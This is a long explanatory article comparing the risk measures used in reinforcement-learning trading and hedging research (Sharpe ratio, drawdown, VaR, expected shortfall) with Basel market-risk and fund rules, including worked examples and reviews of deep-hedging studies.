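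| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Annual Sortino ratio | 1.17 | 0.79 |
| One-day VaR at 99% | 2.28% | No loss (a gain of 0.15%) |
| One-day ES at 97.5% | 2.29% | 3.87% |

B looks safer by VaR and riskier by ES. Its 99% VaR shows no loss because bad days make up exactly 1% of the total, so they fall just beyond the threshold. If the chance of a bad day were 1.1%, VaR would jump to 9.90%, while ES would rise only from 3.87% to 4.27%. This makes VaR an awkward limit on a learned policy. If an agent's reward penalises VaR alone, training can raise the score by moving losses into the worst 1% of days, even if nobody intends it.

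B's ES averages the 1% of days that lose 9.90% with another 1.5% that gain 0.15%. The Basel market-risk standard, as published by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements), defines ES as the average of all potential losses "exceeding the VaR". For a smooth distribution this is equivalent to the formula above, but taken literally it would give 9.90% for B, because B's only losses beyond the VaR are on the bad days.

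The calculation also uses the true probabilities, which a researcher would have to estimate from a record of returns. Over 250 trading days, policy B has an 8% chance of no bad days, so its returns never vary and its Sharpe ratio is infinite. It has a further 20% chance of exactly one bad day, which gives a Sharpe ratio of about 2.7. More than a quarter of one-year tests would therefore make B look far better than it is, even if nobody had tuned the policy to past data.

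### What trading papers report

*PPO-HRAP* (Duong and Huynh, 2026) tests an agent that divides money each day between cash and SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The paper reports a typical set of measures: total return, annualised return, maximum drawdown, and the Sharpe, Sortino and Calmar ratios. (The Calmar ratio is annualised return divided by maximum drawdown.) It does not report VaR or ES.

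On test data from 2020 to 2022, the agent returned a total of 27.62% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.64. Its maximum drawdown was 18.47%, compared with 34.10% for an investor who held the fund throughout. An agent with a fixed penalty on drawdown had a smaller maximum drawdown, 9.51%, but returned only 5.91%. Drawdown is a suitable measure here because it describes losses a client would have experienced, and the reward penalises every increase in it. But the figure comes from a single historical path, and it doesn't show whether an agent that lost 18% gradually over months could lose as much in a single day.

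When Duong and Huynh repeated the training from five random starting points, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.62. A rival agent trained only on profit had better average risk ratios but a lower return. They acknowledge this, describing their method as leading on return, "not as a universal winner on every risk metric". The drawdown result can't be attributed to learning alone, because the executed position was weighted 60% to a written rule and 40% to the network's choice.

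Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, observe that most RL studies optimise a single metric, such as the Sharpe ratio or cumulative return, and argue that this invites an agent to exploit the metric. Their alternative is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × annual return − w₂ × downside deviation + w₃ × differential return + w₄ × Treynor ratio

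Differential return is the margin over a benchmark divided by beta, the portfolio's sensitivity to the market. The Treynor ratio is the return above the risk-free rate divided by beta. The downside term would separate the two example policies, since the downside deviation is 0.68% a day for A and 0.99% for B. The designer decides how much that difference counts by choosing w₂.

The terms with beta are less reassuring because they grow without bound as beta approaches zero. The proof that the reward stays bounded assumes a beta safely above zero (its example is 0.3). A policy that buys some shares and bets against others can easily have a beta of 0.05. It would then get a very large score for a modest return, even though losses on both sets of positions could still ruin it.

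Two papers are a small sample, and hedging research uses ES more often, sometimes as the training objective. But Duong and Huynh also describe the ratios and maximum drawdown as the common way to summarise performance in portfolio problems. If researchers published their agents' daily returns, readers could calculate simple versions of the regulators' figures.

### Basel's rules for trading losses

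The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes international standards for how much capital banks should hold. Its rules on market risk, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), give a bank two ways to calculate capital for its trading positions. The standardised approach applies formulas and parameters fixed by regulators. The internal models approach lets a bank use its own risk model for trading desks that qualify.

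The capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank with an approved model to calculate ES every day at the 97.5% level. The starting point is the loss over ten days. The bank then increases it for positions that would take longer to sell or hedge, using liquidity horizons of 10, 20, 40, 60 or 120 days. The price of a large company's shares has a horizon of 10 days, the price of a small company's shares 20, and the credit spread on a risky corporate bond 60. (A credit spread is the extra yield that investors demand for the risk of default.) The formula is:

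ES = √[ES₁² + Σ (ESⱼ × √((LHⱼ − LHⱼ₋₁) ÷ 10))²], summing over j = 2 to 5

LHⱼ is the j-th horizon on the list, ES₁ is the ten-day ES for the whole portfolio, and ESⱼ is the ten-day ES from only those risk factors whose horizon is at least LHⱼ. For a bond position exposed only to a 60-day spread, every ESⱼ up to the 60-day horizon equals ES₁, and the ESⱼ for the last horizon is zero. The ten-day ES is therefore multiplied by √(1 + 1 + 2 + 2), or 2.45, so $1 million becomes $2.45 million.

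The figure must also reflect a crisis. The bank looks for the twelve months since at least 2007 that would have hurt its current portfolio most. Long price histories don't exist for everything a bank trades, so it makes the stressed calculation with a reduced set of risk factors and scales up the result:

stressed ES = ES(reduced, stressed) × ES(full, current) ÷ ES(reduced, current)

The last ratio may not fall below 1. If the reduced set has an ES of $12 million in the stressed year and $4 million in the latest year, and the full set has an ES of $5 million in the latest year, the ratio is 5/4, or 1.25. The stressed ES is then $12 million × 1.25, or $15 million. The reduced set must account for at least 75% of the full set's ES in the latest year, and here it accounts for 80%.

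The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks to test their risk models by comparing each day's loss with a one-day 99% VaR and counting each loss above it as an exception. A bank with up to four exceptions in 250 trading days is in the green zone, and the multiplier on its modelled capital is 1.5. Five to nine exceptions put it in the amber zone, where the multiplier rises from 1.70 to 1.92. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2 and the supervisor may withdraw the model. The test for individual desks is looser, and a desk must switch to the standardised approach if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level.

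*The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book*, an article in the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*, notes that ES has replaced VaR for calculating capital, but VaR remains central to backtesting. VaR is easier to test because each day's loss either exceeds the forecast or does not. Testing ES would mean relying on about six observations a year, because ES is an average over the worst 2.5% of days.

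The other check is the profit-and-loss attribution test, which compares two estimates of a desk's daily result, one from the risk model and one from the traders' pricing systems. Both apply today's prices to yesterday's closing positions. Over 250 days, the desk passes comfortably if the rank correlation between the two series is above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.09. It fails if the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12, and must then use the standardised approach. A desk run by a learned policy can pass this test and still trade badly, because the test only checks that the risk model values positions roughly as the traders' systems do.

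### Where these rules stand in December 2026

Basel standards bind banks only once their jurisdiction puts them into law. Canada and Japan have done this for the FRTB. In the EU, the UK and the US, banks with approved models still calculate market-risk capital under the older Basel rules, which are based mainly on a ten-day 99% VaR and a second VaR calculated from a year of market stress.

**European Union.** Banks must use the FRTB to calculate their capital requirements from 1 January 2027. The Commission has postponed this date twice and has no power to do so again. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted in June, softens the rules until the end of 2029. During that period the attribution test is used only for monitoring and doesn't directly affect capital, because the Commission found that some desks had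 failed it for reasons not necessarily linked to their models. Banks whose capital requirement would rise under the FRTB may apply a multiplier that offsets the increase. They may also run the internal-model calculation weekly instead of daily, although a reinforcement-learning agent could turn over its whole portfolio several times between calculations.

Parliament and the Council have three months to object to the relief, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. That period can be extended by another three months, to early December. In August, the EBA (2026), the EU's banking authority, described the act as still under scrutiny. Further changes are coming, and Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported on 3 December that dealers want a new parameter to recognise diversification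 across asset classes.

In its June document, the Commission expects British banks to apply the new standardised approach from 2027 and the new internal models approach from 2028. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, proposed to adopt Basel's ES model and to grant permission to use it desk by desk.

The United States has not yet adopted the ES standard because its new capital rules are still proposals. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued them in March 2026, rescinding a controversial 2023 version, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported for Reuters that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that a final vote should come by the end of the year.

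Even where the new rules apply, perhaps only a few banks will use the ES model. BMO and UBS, which are already under the FRTB, both chose the standardised approach (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Bautzer (2026) found in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the June relief had done little to encourage internal models in Europe. Risk managers expect the wider reforms to increase the use of these models only slightly, on a limited number of desks (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). A bank that uses a learned policy to run a hedging desk will probably calculate the desk's capital with the regulators' formulas, which take no account of how the policy makes its decisions.

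### VaR limits on funds

The Basel rules set the capital that a bank must hold against its positions, whereas two sets of rules for funds use VaR to restrict the positions. SEC Rule 18f-4 applies to US registered funds that make more than limited use of derivatives, which usually means derivatives exposure above 10% of net assets. The fund's VaR must not exceed 200% of the VaR of a reference portfolio, such as an unleveraged index with a similar mix of assets. If no suitable reference exists, the limit is 20% of the fund's net assets. The fund calculates VaR at 99% confidence over 20 trading days, using at least three years of market data, and checks compliance at least once each business day. A fund that exceeds the limit must come back under it promptly, and if it is still over after five business days, it must report to its board.

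In the EU, the UCITS rules cover investment funds that managers may sell to the public across member states. Funds with complex derivatives strategies use value at risk (VaR), and the 2010 guidelines from ESMA's predecessor set nearly the same limits. They cap a fund's VaR at 200% of a reference portfolio's VaR, or at 20% of net assets, measured at 99% confidence over one month. One year of market data is normally enough for the calculation. If losses exceed VaR on more than four days out of 250, the fund's manager must report this to senior management.

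| Setting | Measure | Horizon | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical RL trading paper | Sharpe ratio, maximum drawdown | Whole test period | Years chosen by the researchers |
| Basel capital, internal model | ES at 97.5% | 10 to 120 days | Worst 12 months since at least 2007 |
| Basel risk-model backtest | VaR at 99% | One day | 250 trading days |
| US funds, Rule 18f-4 | VaR at 99% | 20 trading days | At least three years |
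| EU funds, UCITS | VaR at 99% | One month | Normally at least one year |

Over 20 days, adding up daily returns without compounding, policy A has a 99% VaR of 9.4%. Policy B's is 17.1%, because the chance of two or more bad days in 20 is about 1.7%. Both are under the 20% limit, but the 20-day VaR captures a risk in B that the one-day VaR misses. Multiplying the one-day VaR by √20, a common shortcut, would still show no loss for B. The UCITS guidelines allow this shortcut only on the assumption that returns are normal and independent, and B's are far from normal.

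### Episodes, crises and closing positions

RL training scores whole episodes. For the agent that sells 100,000 shares, an episode is one day, which matches the horizon of a bank's backtest. For an agent that manages a portfolio, an episode may last a year or more, and a risk penalty on its total result doesn't limit the loss on any particular day. Such an agent could lose 25% by June, recover by December and incur no penalty, while the firm's risk managers would have stopped it in the spring. Daily risk figures are also hard to convert into annual ones. Policy A's 97.5% ES is 2.3% over one day, 6.9% over ten and about 24% over a year, but these conversions work only because its returns are normal and independent. If a learned policy takes more risk after a loss, its returns are not independent.

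Researchers and regulators also use different data. Duong and Huynh trained their agent on 2010 to 2017, a period with no crisis like that of 2008, although their test period includes the crash of March 2020, which makes it a better test than many. A bank must instead find the worst year for the portfolio it holds today. If a portfolio's daily standard deviation is 1% in an ordinary year and 2.5% in a stressed one, its ten-day ES rises from roughly 7% to 18%, ignoring the mean.

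Researchers' risk measures also include the effect of the agent's reactions to the market, which Basel's ES leaves out. The written rule in Duong and Huynh's system, for example, targets full investment in a calm rising market and a short position in the index, equal to 80% of the portfolio, in a falling market under extreme stress. A backtest of the strategy shows smaller losses if the agent cut its position in time. Basel's ES takes the position at today's close, which may be fully invested, and applies the price changes of a crisis to it as though nobody reacted. The bank's figure will usually be much worse, and the researchers' figure will understate the risk if the agent could not have sold at the prices in its simulator.

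Using closing positions causes a more serious problem for policies that trade within the day. Suppose a market-making agent holds $50 million of bonds at noon and none at the close. The VaR calculated from its closing portfolio is zero, even though a 2% fall in prices at noon would have cost $1 million. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* acknowledges that intraday trading can produce losses above the risk measure, and describes them as "simply outside the scope of what the measure is intended to capture".

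The backtest captures some of this risk indirectly. Banks count exceptions in both hypothetical results, which assume closing positions stay unchanged, and actual results, which include intraday trading, and they use the higher count. With a VaR of zero, every losing day is an exception for the market-making desk, so thirteen losing days in a year would disqualify it from the internal models approach. The bank would then calculate the desk's capital under the standardised approach, which also relies largely on closing positions. Banks are also expected under the Basel rules to avoid excessive intraday exposures, but the rules don't define "excessive". In practice, the real constraint on this agent is the firm's intraday position limit.

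### What a 250-day backtest can reveal

Suppose a bank's VaR model is exactly right, so that losses exceed the 99% VaR on 1% of days. If the days are independent, the probability of k exceptions in 250 days is:

P(k) = [250! ÷ (k! × (250 − k)!)] × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Adding the probabilities for zero to four exceptions gives 89.2%. The correct model therefore has five or more exceptions, and lands outside the green zone, 10.8% of the time. For a model whose VaR covers only 98% of days, losses exceed the VaR twice as often as they should, yet it still has four or fewer exceptions 43.9% of the time. The Basel Committee publishes the full set of probabilities, from which these follow:

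| Days the VaR really covers | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The backtest is good at detecting very inaccurate models but often misses moderately inaccurate ones. The Basel Committee acknowledges this and explains that it uses three zones because any single threshold would either reject too many accurate models or accept too many inaccurate ones. A firm would need roughly 1,600 trading days of data, or more than six years, to distinguish 99% coverage from 98% with at most a 5% chance of either error. If the firm retrains its agent every month, even one year of results mixes about twelve versions of the policy.

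Exceptions may also cluster. A learned policy can perform well while the market resembles its training data, then lose money for a week once the market no longer does. The table assumes that days are independent, so it understates how often a bad run follows a year with few exceptions.

The size of an exception doesn't affect the count either. If a bank ran policy B with a perfectly accurate VaR model, B would be in the green zone in 89.2% of years, the same as policy A. A's exceptions are typically losses of 2% to 3%, whereas B's are all losses of 9.90%.

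### Why the two sides measure differently

Much of this difference is defensible because the measures serve different purposes. Capital rules set how large a buffer a bank needs to survive its losses, while a Sharpe ratio helps the bank's managers and shareholders judge whether its trades were worth making. A regulator who set capital by the Sharpe ratio would let a bank hold less capital because its profits had been good, which is roughly the opposite of what the rules should do. ES alone is also a poor way for researchers to compare agents, because it would rank an agent that never trades above every other.

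It is also reasonable to assume unchanged positions when setting a capital buffer. Crises are often bad because everybody wants to sell at once, and a bank that relied on its agent to sell in time might find no buyers. Ignoring the agent's skill is prudent when nobody has seen it work in a crisis. The assumption also makes banks easier to compare, since two banks with the same closing portfolio need similar capital whether a person or a network chose it.

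The reply is weaker for funds. A fund's VaR limit directly restricts what the agent may hold, so a researcher proposing an agent for such a fund needs to know whether it would stay within the limit. Even an excellent Sharpe ratio and maximum drawdown don't show whether it would.

That only partly justifies leaving regulators' measures out of the papers. Calling a policy "risk-controlled" makes a claim about its losses, and policy B shows that a Sharpe ratio is weak support for that claim. Reporting a one-day ES from the test period would add one line to a table. Running the fixed policy through 2008 would take more work, because some agents' inputs, such as detailed order-book records, may not go back that far. But 2008 prices are easy to obtain for an agent that trades an index fund once a day.

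## Can an agent be trained to respect a risk limit?

Suppose a bank wants to keep a hedging agent's expected shortfall (ES, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases) below $1 million. The designers can subtract a risk penalty from the agent's reward, train it to minimise ES, or train it to maximise profit subject to a risk constraint. Any of these methods can produce a policy that takes less risk, but none guarantees that the agent's ES will stay below $1 million.

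### A penalty puts a price on risk

Suppose an agent chooses how many shares, x, to hold overnight. Each share has an expected profit m and a standard deviation s, and the reward subtracts a penalty with weight λ:

reward = m × x − λ × s² × x²

This is highest at x = m ÷ (2λs²). With m = $0.02, s = $1 and λ = 0.0001, the best position is 100 shares. If the agent's inputs imply m = $0.03 for the next day, the best position is 150 shares. A λ that keeps the agent at 100 shares on an ordinary day therefore lets it hold more whenever a trade looks unusually good, which is also when a wrong forecast loses the most money.

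Choosing several weights at once is harder. Srivastava and colleagues, whose reward has four terms, used a grid search, training a separate agent for each of many combinations of weights and comparing the results on historical data. The terms have different units, since the return is annual and the downside deviation is daily. If these two terms have equal weights, an extra 0.31 percentage points of annual return offsets the whole difference in downside deviation between policies A and B from the previous section, even though B sometimes loses 9.9% in a day. The paper suggests rescaling the terms, which fixes the units, but somebody must still decide how much return a given risk is worth.

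The paper's tests included a charge of 0.1% per trade and compared the agent with strategies from a trading platform called Ticheron. On NVIDIA shares, the agent's largest drawdown was 8%, compared with up to 15% for the other strategies. This is weak evidence because it covers only one company's shares and the paper gives no clear test dates.

Duong and Huynh make the weight depend on the market. Their agent pays a penalty for each increase in drawdown, with this weight:

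weight = 0.05 × (1 + 0.5 × z), but never below zero

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the VIX, an index of expected volatility, exceeds its average over the past year. The weight is 0.10 at z = 2 and zero at z = −2, so in a very calm market the agent receives no penalty for a new drawdown beyond the loss itself.

Duong and Huynh chose their settings on data from 2018 and 2019, and charged every method 0.1% of the value traded. The baselines were holding the fund, two written rules for adjusting exposure, and four RL agents with simpler rewards. One of these agents had a fixed penalty on drawdown, and its results show that the effect of a penalty can be unpredictable. Its maximum drawdown was 9.51% in the main run but averaged 35.54% over five runs with different random seeds, slightly worse than holding the fund. The five seeds include the one from the main run, but the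 reported spread of 3.2 percentage points is far too small for 9.51% to be among the results, so the two figures cannot come from the same set-up. On funds that track the Nasdaq-100 and the Dow Jones, this agent did exactly as well as holding the fund.

Duong and Huynh's own agent was much steadier, with an average maximum drawdown of 18.76% over the five runs, though a written rule supplies 60% of its position. Its turnover over the three-year test was 51 times the portfolio's value, which costs about 5% of that value at 0.1% per trade. At 0.3%, the same trades would have left it behind an investor who held the fund.

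### Minimising ES directly

Instead of pricing risk, designers can make ES the quantity that training minimises. The obvious way to calculate ES is to sort the losses and average the worst ones, which is awkward when every change to the policy alters the order. Rockafellar and Uryasev published a more convenient formula in 2000, and Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, used a version of it to train hedging agents. If L is the loss over an episode:

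ES at level α = the minimum, over all w, of w + average(max(L − w, 0)) ÷ (1 − α)

Suppose ten equally likely losses, in thousands of dollars, are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10. The worst 20% are 6 and 10, so ES at the 80% level is their average, 8. In the formula with w = 6, only the loss of 10 exceeds w, by 4. The average excess across all ten losses is 0.4, and 6 + 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 8. No other w gives a lower answer. For example, w = 0 gives 11.5 and w = 10 gives 10. The best w is the value at risk (VaR), and training can adjust it along with the network's weights.

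Training also needs to know how a small change in each network weight, θ, would change ES. In a hedging simulator, the loss is a known formula of the agent's positions, so a computer can differentiate it:

gradient = average(slope of L with respect to θ, counted only where L > w) ÷ (1 − α)

An execution agent's sales may move the price in ways that no formula describes. Designers can then use a policy gradient, which requires only that the agent choose its actions partly at random:

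policy gradient = average(max(L − w, 0) × slope of log P with respect to θ) ÷ (1 − α)

P is the probability the policy assigned to the actions it took. Training moves θ in the opposite direction, so actions that often precede very bad results become less probable.

In both formulas, an episode with a loss below w contributes nothing. Buehler and his co-authors trained on batches of 256 simulated price paths. At the 50% level about 128 of them affect each update, but at the 99% level fewer than three do, so each update is very noisy. Larger batches reduce the noise, and simulated paths take little computation to generate. Real history is harder to extend, since a year of trading has only two or three days in its worst 1%. Designers can also simulate bad markets more often than they occur and give each one less weight, but then they have to decide what a bad market looks like.

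Even if the training works perfectly, it finds the lowest expected shortfall available in the simulator. That might be $700,000 or $1.4 million, because the formula doesn't include the bank's $1 million limit.

### Constraints, and why an average is not a limit

A constrained decision process does include the limit. The designers define a cost, such as the size of the position at the close, and a maximum average cost, d. Training then looks for the most profitable policy whose average cost is at most d. The usual technique adds a Lagrange multiplier, which is a penalty weight that training adjusts by itself:

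score = average profit − λ × (average cost − d)

new λ = λ + step × (measured average cost − d), but never below zero

Suppose d is 100 shares, the step is 0.01 and λ starts at 0.5. If the average position in the first round is 130 shares, λ rises to 0.8 and the agent becomes more cautious. If the next average is 90, λ falls to 0.7. The process may eventually settle near an average of 100. This improves on a fixed penalty because the bank can state its limit in shares or dollars instead of guessing λ.

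However, an agent that holds 0 shares on half the days and 200 on the other half also has an average position of 100. It meets the constraint on the average but breaks a ceiling of 100 shares half the time. Training may well produce this pattern, because it can be more profitable. If the expected profit per share is $3 on half the days and $1 on the rest, holding 100 shares every day earns an average of $200 a day. Holding 200 shares on the $3 days and none on the others earns an average of $300.

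A better choice of cost helps. If the cost is 1 on any day when the position exceeds 100 shares and 0 otherwise, d = 1% allows about two or three breaches a year. If the cost is instead the excess above 100 shares and d = 0, the constraint in principle forbids any breach. However, λ can then only rise, because the measured excess is never negative, and training still tests the limit only on simulated days. ES can also be constrained, using the formula above, but the result then depends again on those few tail episodes.

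For position and order limits, designers can do better by building the limit into the policy's last step. In Buehler and his co-authors' framework, the network proposes a trade and a fixed function turns it into a permitted one. Their example is a cap on vega, the sensitivity of an option's value to volatility. If the cap is 200 and the proposed trade has a vega of 500, the agent trades 40% of the proposed amount. But the network gets no useful training signal while its proposals are outside the permitted range, because changing them doesn't change the trade. To address this, Buehler and his co-authors suggest penalizing the gap between the proposed and permitted trades.

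This method can cap any quantity the system can calculate before it trades. It can't cap expected shortfall in the same way, because expected shortfall depends on what prices do afterwards. A safety layer applies the same idea outside the policy.

### When the best plan changes after the first move

Minimising ES over several periods also creates a problem economists call time inconsistency. Suppose a desk measures ES over the worst 10% of outcomes. There is an 80% chance that the price rises tomorrow and the desk makes $1 million. If the price falls instead, the agent must choose between selling at once, for a total loss of $6 million, and waiting another day. Waiting carries an 80% chance of a $2 million total loss and a 20% chance of a $10 million total loss.

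| Plan if the price falls | ES today | ES after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sell at once | $6.0 million | $6 million |
| Wait | $5.2 million | $10 million |

As of today, waiting has only a 4% probability of leading to the $10 million loss. The other 6% in the worst 10% of outcomes consists of $2 million losses, so ES is (4 × 10 + 6 × 2) ÷ 10, or $5.2 million, and waiting is the better plan. After the price falls, the probability of the $10 million loss is 20%, so that loss accounts for all of the worst 10% and selling is better. The probabilities in the tree have not changed, and the desk has learned only that the price fell, which the plan already allowed for.

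An agent trained to minimise ES over the whole episode will learn to wait. If the desk also has an ES limit of $8 million and recalculates ES daily, waiting meets the limit today but breaks it after a fall, even though the agent is doing what it was trained to do.

One remedy is for the designers to commit to the original plan by keeping w at the value that was best at the start, here $2 million, and judging later choices by the average loss beyond w. After the fall, that average is $1.6 million for waiting and $4 million for selling, so the agent still waits. The policy's inputs must include the losses so far as well as market data, because those losses determine how close the total is to w. The risk managers, however, will still see an ES of $10 million.

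Another remedy is to work backwards and apply ES at every step. After the fall, selling has the lower ES, so today's calculation treats a fall as a certain loss of $6 million. The agent then plans to sell after a fall, and does so if one happens. This nested measure is consistent but can be very cautious, since over many steps it takes the worst cases of the worst cases. It also differs from the ES that a bank reports.

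Designers can also replace ES with a time-consistent measure, such as the entropic risk measure, which is the logarithm of the average of exp(λ × loss), divided by λ. Buehler and his co-authors used it in their experiments with trading costs. A sum of daily penalties is also time-consistent. But a firm that trains on one measure and reports another has to check separately that the reported measure stays within its limit.

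### Deep hedging

Research on option hedging has taken direct risk minimisation furthest. Buehler and his three co-authors, who worked at JP Morgan and ETH Zurich, gave the field its main method, and the journal *Quantitative Finance* published their paper in 2019. A bank has sold an option, and a neural network decides each day how much of each hedging instrument to hold. The final result is:

result = price received − payout on the option + trading gains − trading costs

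Deep hedging trains a neural network on many simulated price paths, adjusting its weights to reduce a chosen risk measure, such as expected shortfall (ES). Traditionally, traders derive a hedge from a pricing model that ignores trading costs, then adjust it by judgement. Deep hedging replaces both steps and works with any simulator that can produce price paths.

The first experiments covered 30 days of daily hedging in a Heston model, a simulated market where volatility changes at random. The network could trade the share and a contract on its variance. Without trading costs, a network trained on ES at the 50% level performed about as well as the hedge derived from the Heston model, a benchmark that should be hard to beat in that market. A network trained at the 99% level had smaller extreme losses but a larger average error. Buehler and colleagues also calculated that, to make its risk acceptable,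 the bank would have to charge 1.94 for the option at the 50% level and 3.49 at the 99% level, compared with the standard price of 1.69.

### Is the agent hedging or speculating?

Prices in those experiments had no upward trend, so the network couldn't make money on average by betting on one. A simulator fitted to real markets usually does have a trend. Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021), in a second *Deep Hedging* paper, point out that the S&P 500 had risen for ten years, which makes owning shares and selling insurance against a crash look like reliable ways to make money. A network trained on such data learns a mixture of a true hedge and a bet unrelated to the option, and the bet fails if the trend was an accident of the sample.

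To fix this, they remove the trend before training the hedge. They first train an agent that has nothing to hedge, so everything it earns is speculative. They then reweight the simulated paths, giving less weight to those on which this agent earned more. Under the new weights, no strategy makes money on average after costs, so a second agent trained on them learns only to hedge.

François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, tested how much speculation remains when the trend is not removed. They fitted a simulator to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020 and trained agents to hedge a 63-day call option worth 3.16. They then subtracted the ordinary delta hedge from each agent's positions and examined the remaining trades as a separate strategy. If that strategy makes money on average and has a negative ES, it is safer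 than doing nothing according to the risk measure, so the agent has a reason to add it regardless of what hedging the option requires.

| ES level used in training | Average profit of the difference | ES of the difference | Correlation with the delta hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.37 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 1.37 | 0.07 | −0.27 |
| 85% | −0.04 | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| 95% | −0.37 | 2.12 | 0.97 |

At the 20% level, ES is the average of the worst 80% of outcomes, so an agent can improve it through many ordinary gains. Agents trained at levels up to 50% practically stopped hedging and bet on the index. Agents trained at 85% and above held positions close to the delta hedge, with some useful adjustments. The 50% result is the opposite of what the 2018 experiments found at that level, probably mainly because prices in François and colleagues' simulator rose by about 15% a year.

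The agent's largest gains over the delta hedge came from speculation. At the 50% level, its expected shortfall (ES) was 0.79 lower than the delta hedge's. At the 95% level, it was only about 4% lower (3.10 against 3.22). Basel uses 97.5%, where these results suggest that speculation contributes less than at 50%. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) ran the same check on agents that also trade options and found no speculative component.

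### Tests on real prices

In tests on real S&P 500 prices, deep hedging usually had smaller bad losses than the textbook hedge, though the margin varied a great deal.

*Deep kernel hedging* (2026) tested hedges of a ten-day call option using index prices from January 2010 to May 2026. Averaged over ten training runs, expected shortfall at the 95% level was 1.06% of the index price for deep hedging and 1.41% for the Black-Scholes delta hedge, a reduction of about a quarter. The paper's own variant reduced it to 0.98%. Deep hedging's smaller tail losses came with a slightly larger average absolute error than Black-Scholes's (0.37% against 0.35%).

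How much an agent appears to reduce risk depends on the benchmark. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent in a Heston simulator and then ran it on S&P 500 data. The standard deviation of its results was 59% lower than with a delta hedge. But the agent could also trade an option, and a textbook hedge with the same two instruments reduced the standard deviation by 52%. Against that fairer benchmark, the agent's standard deviation was about 15% lower. The gain carried over almost intact from the simulator to real data.

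Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, used real S&P 500 option prices and separated training and test data by date more carefully than the other studies. For each test year from 2015 to 2023, the study trained an agent on data ending two years earlier, used the year before the test year to select the model, and tested it only on the test year. The reward penalised daily losses. Downside variance was significantly lower than with Black-Scholes in seven of the nine years. ES was better in all nine years, but the improvement was significant at the 5% level only in 2021. The tests assumed no trading costs.

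Zernikov also found that the agents, which hedged a call option by selling the index short, sold less of the index than Black-Scholes prescribes. This is often sensible, because volatility tends to rise when the index falls, which cushions the option's loss. In 2022, however, the index fell by 19.9% and volatility rose too little to help. On days when the index and the option both fell, the agent's hedge recovered 92% of the average loss on the option, compared with 101% for the Black-Scholes hedge. The agent did significantly worse than Black-Scholes that year on the objective it was trained to optimize. The smaller hedge also allowed the portfolio to gain when the index rose, which probably helps to explain why the agents' average profit beat the benchmark in eight years out of nine. Zernikov then replaced the networks with short, human-readable formulas, which kept much of the advantage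 but did badly in the same difficult markets.

Kumar (2026) reports a clearly negative result on Bitcoin options in *Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions*. The study tested three networks trained on ES at the 95% level against three classical hedges, with hourly adjustments for up to a day and a 0.025% cost on each trade. The test covered 11,546 episodes between September 2023 and December 2024.

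| Hedge | Average result | ES at 95% | Trades per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-Scholes delta | −$39 | $885 | 20.4 |
| Leland (delta adjusted for costs) | −$39 | $886 | 20.4 |
| Whalley-Wilmott (no-trade band) | −$30 | $864 | 2.5 |
| Three networks | −$47 to −$51 | $966 to $995 | 20.4 |

The Whalley-Wilmott rule, published in 1997, leaves the hedge alone until it has drifted a set distance from the target. The networks never learned anything like it. Kumar added a penalty on turnover to two of them, with a weight twenty times larger in one than in the other, and both still traded at almost every step. (Kumar writes that the networks did worse on every measure, but two of them had slightly lower trading costs than Black-Scholes.)

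Kumar suggests that the networks had too little data, which is plausible. The free data covered only the first day of each month, so the 8,922 training episodes came from about 37 days. The worst 5% is roughly 450 episodes, many of which must share the same few bad days. The test data have the same weakness, covering only 16 distinct days. The networks' average result was significantly worse than the no-trade band's, but the gap between Black-Scholes and the one network Kumar formally compared with it was of borderline significance.

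### Fewer losses or smaller losses?

In *Autonomous AI Agents for Option Hedging* (March 2026), Hu, Chen and colleagues measured how often a hedge loses money as well as how much. They compared two RL methods, RLOP and QLBS, with three standard models: Black-Scholes, a jump-diffusion model that allows sudden price jumps, and a stochastic-volatility model. The options were calls on SPY, an S&P 500 fund, and on XOP, an energy fund. The two test periods were the first quarter of 2020, which includes the pandemic crash, and the calmer second quarter of 2025.

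On each trading day they fitted every method to that day's option prices and simulated the sale of a call with about 28 days left. They adjusted the hedge once a day until the option expired, and each trade incurred a cost proportional to its size. The tests cover eight slices, one for each combination of two funds, two periods and two strike prices (the market's forward price and 3% above it). Shortfall probability is the share of days on which the call sold that day ended in a loss after costs.

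| Fund, period and strike | Days | Lowest ES, worst 5% | Lowest shortfall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPY, 2020, at forward | 23 | Black-Scholes | RLOP (91%) |
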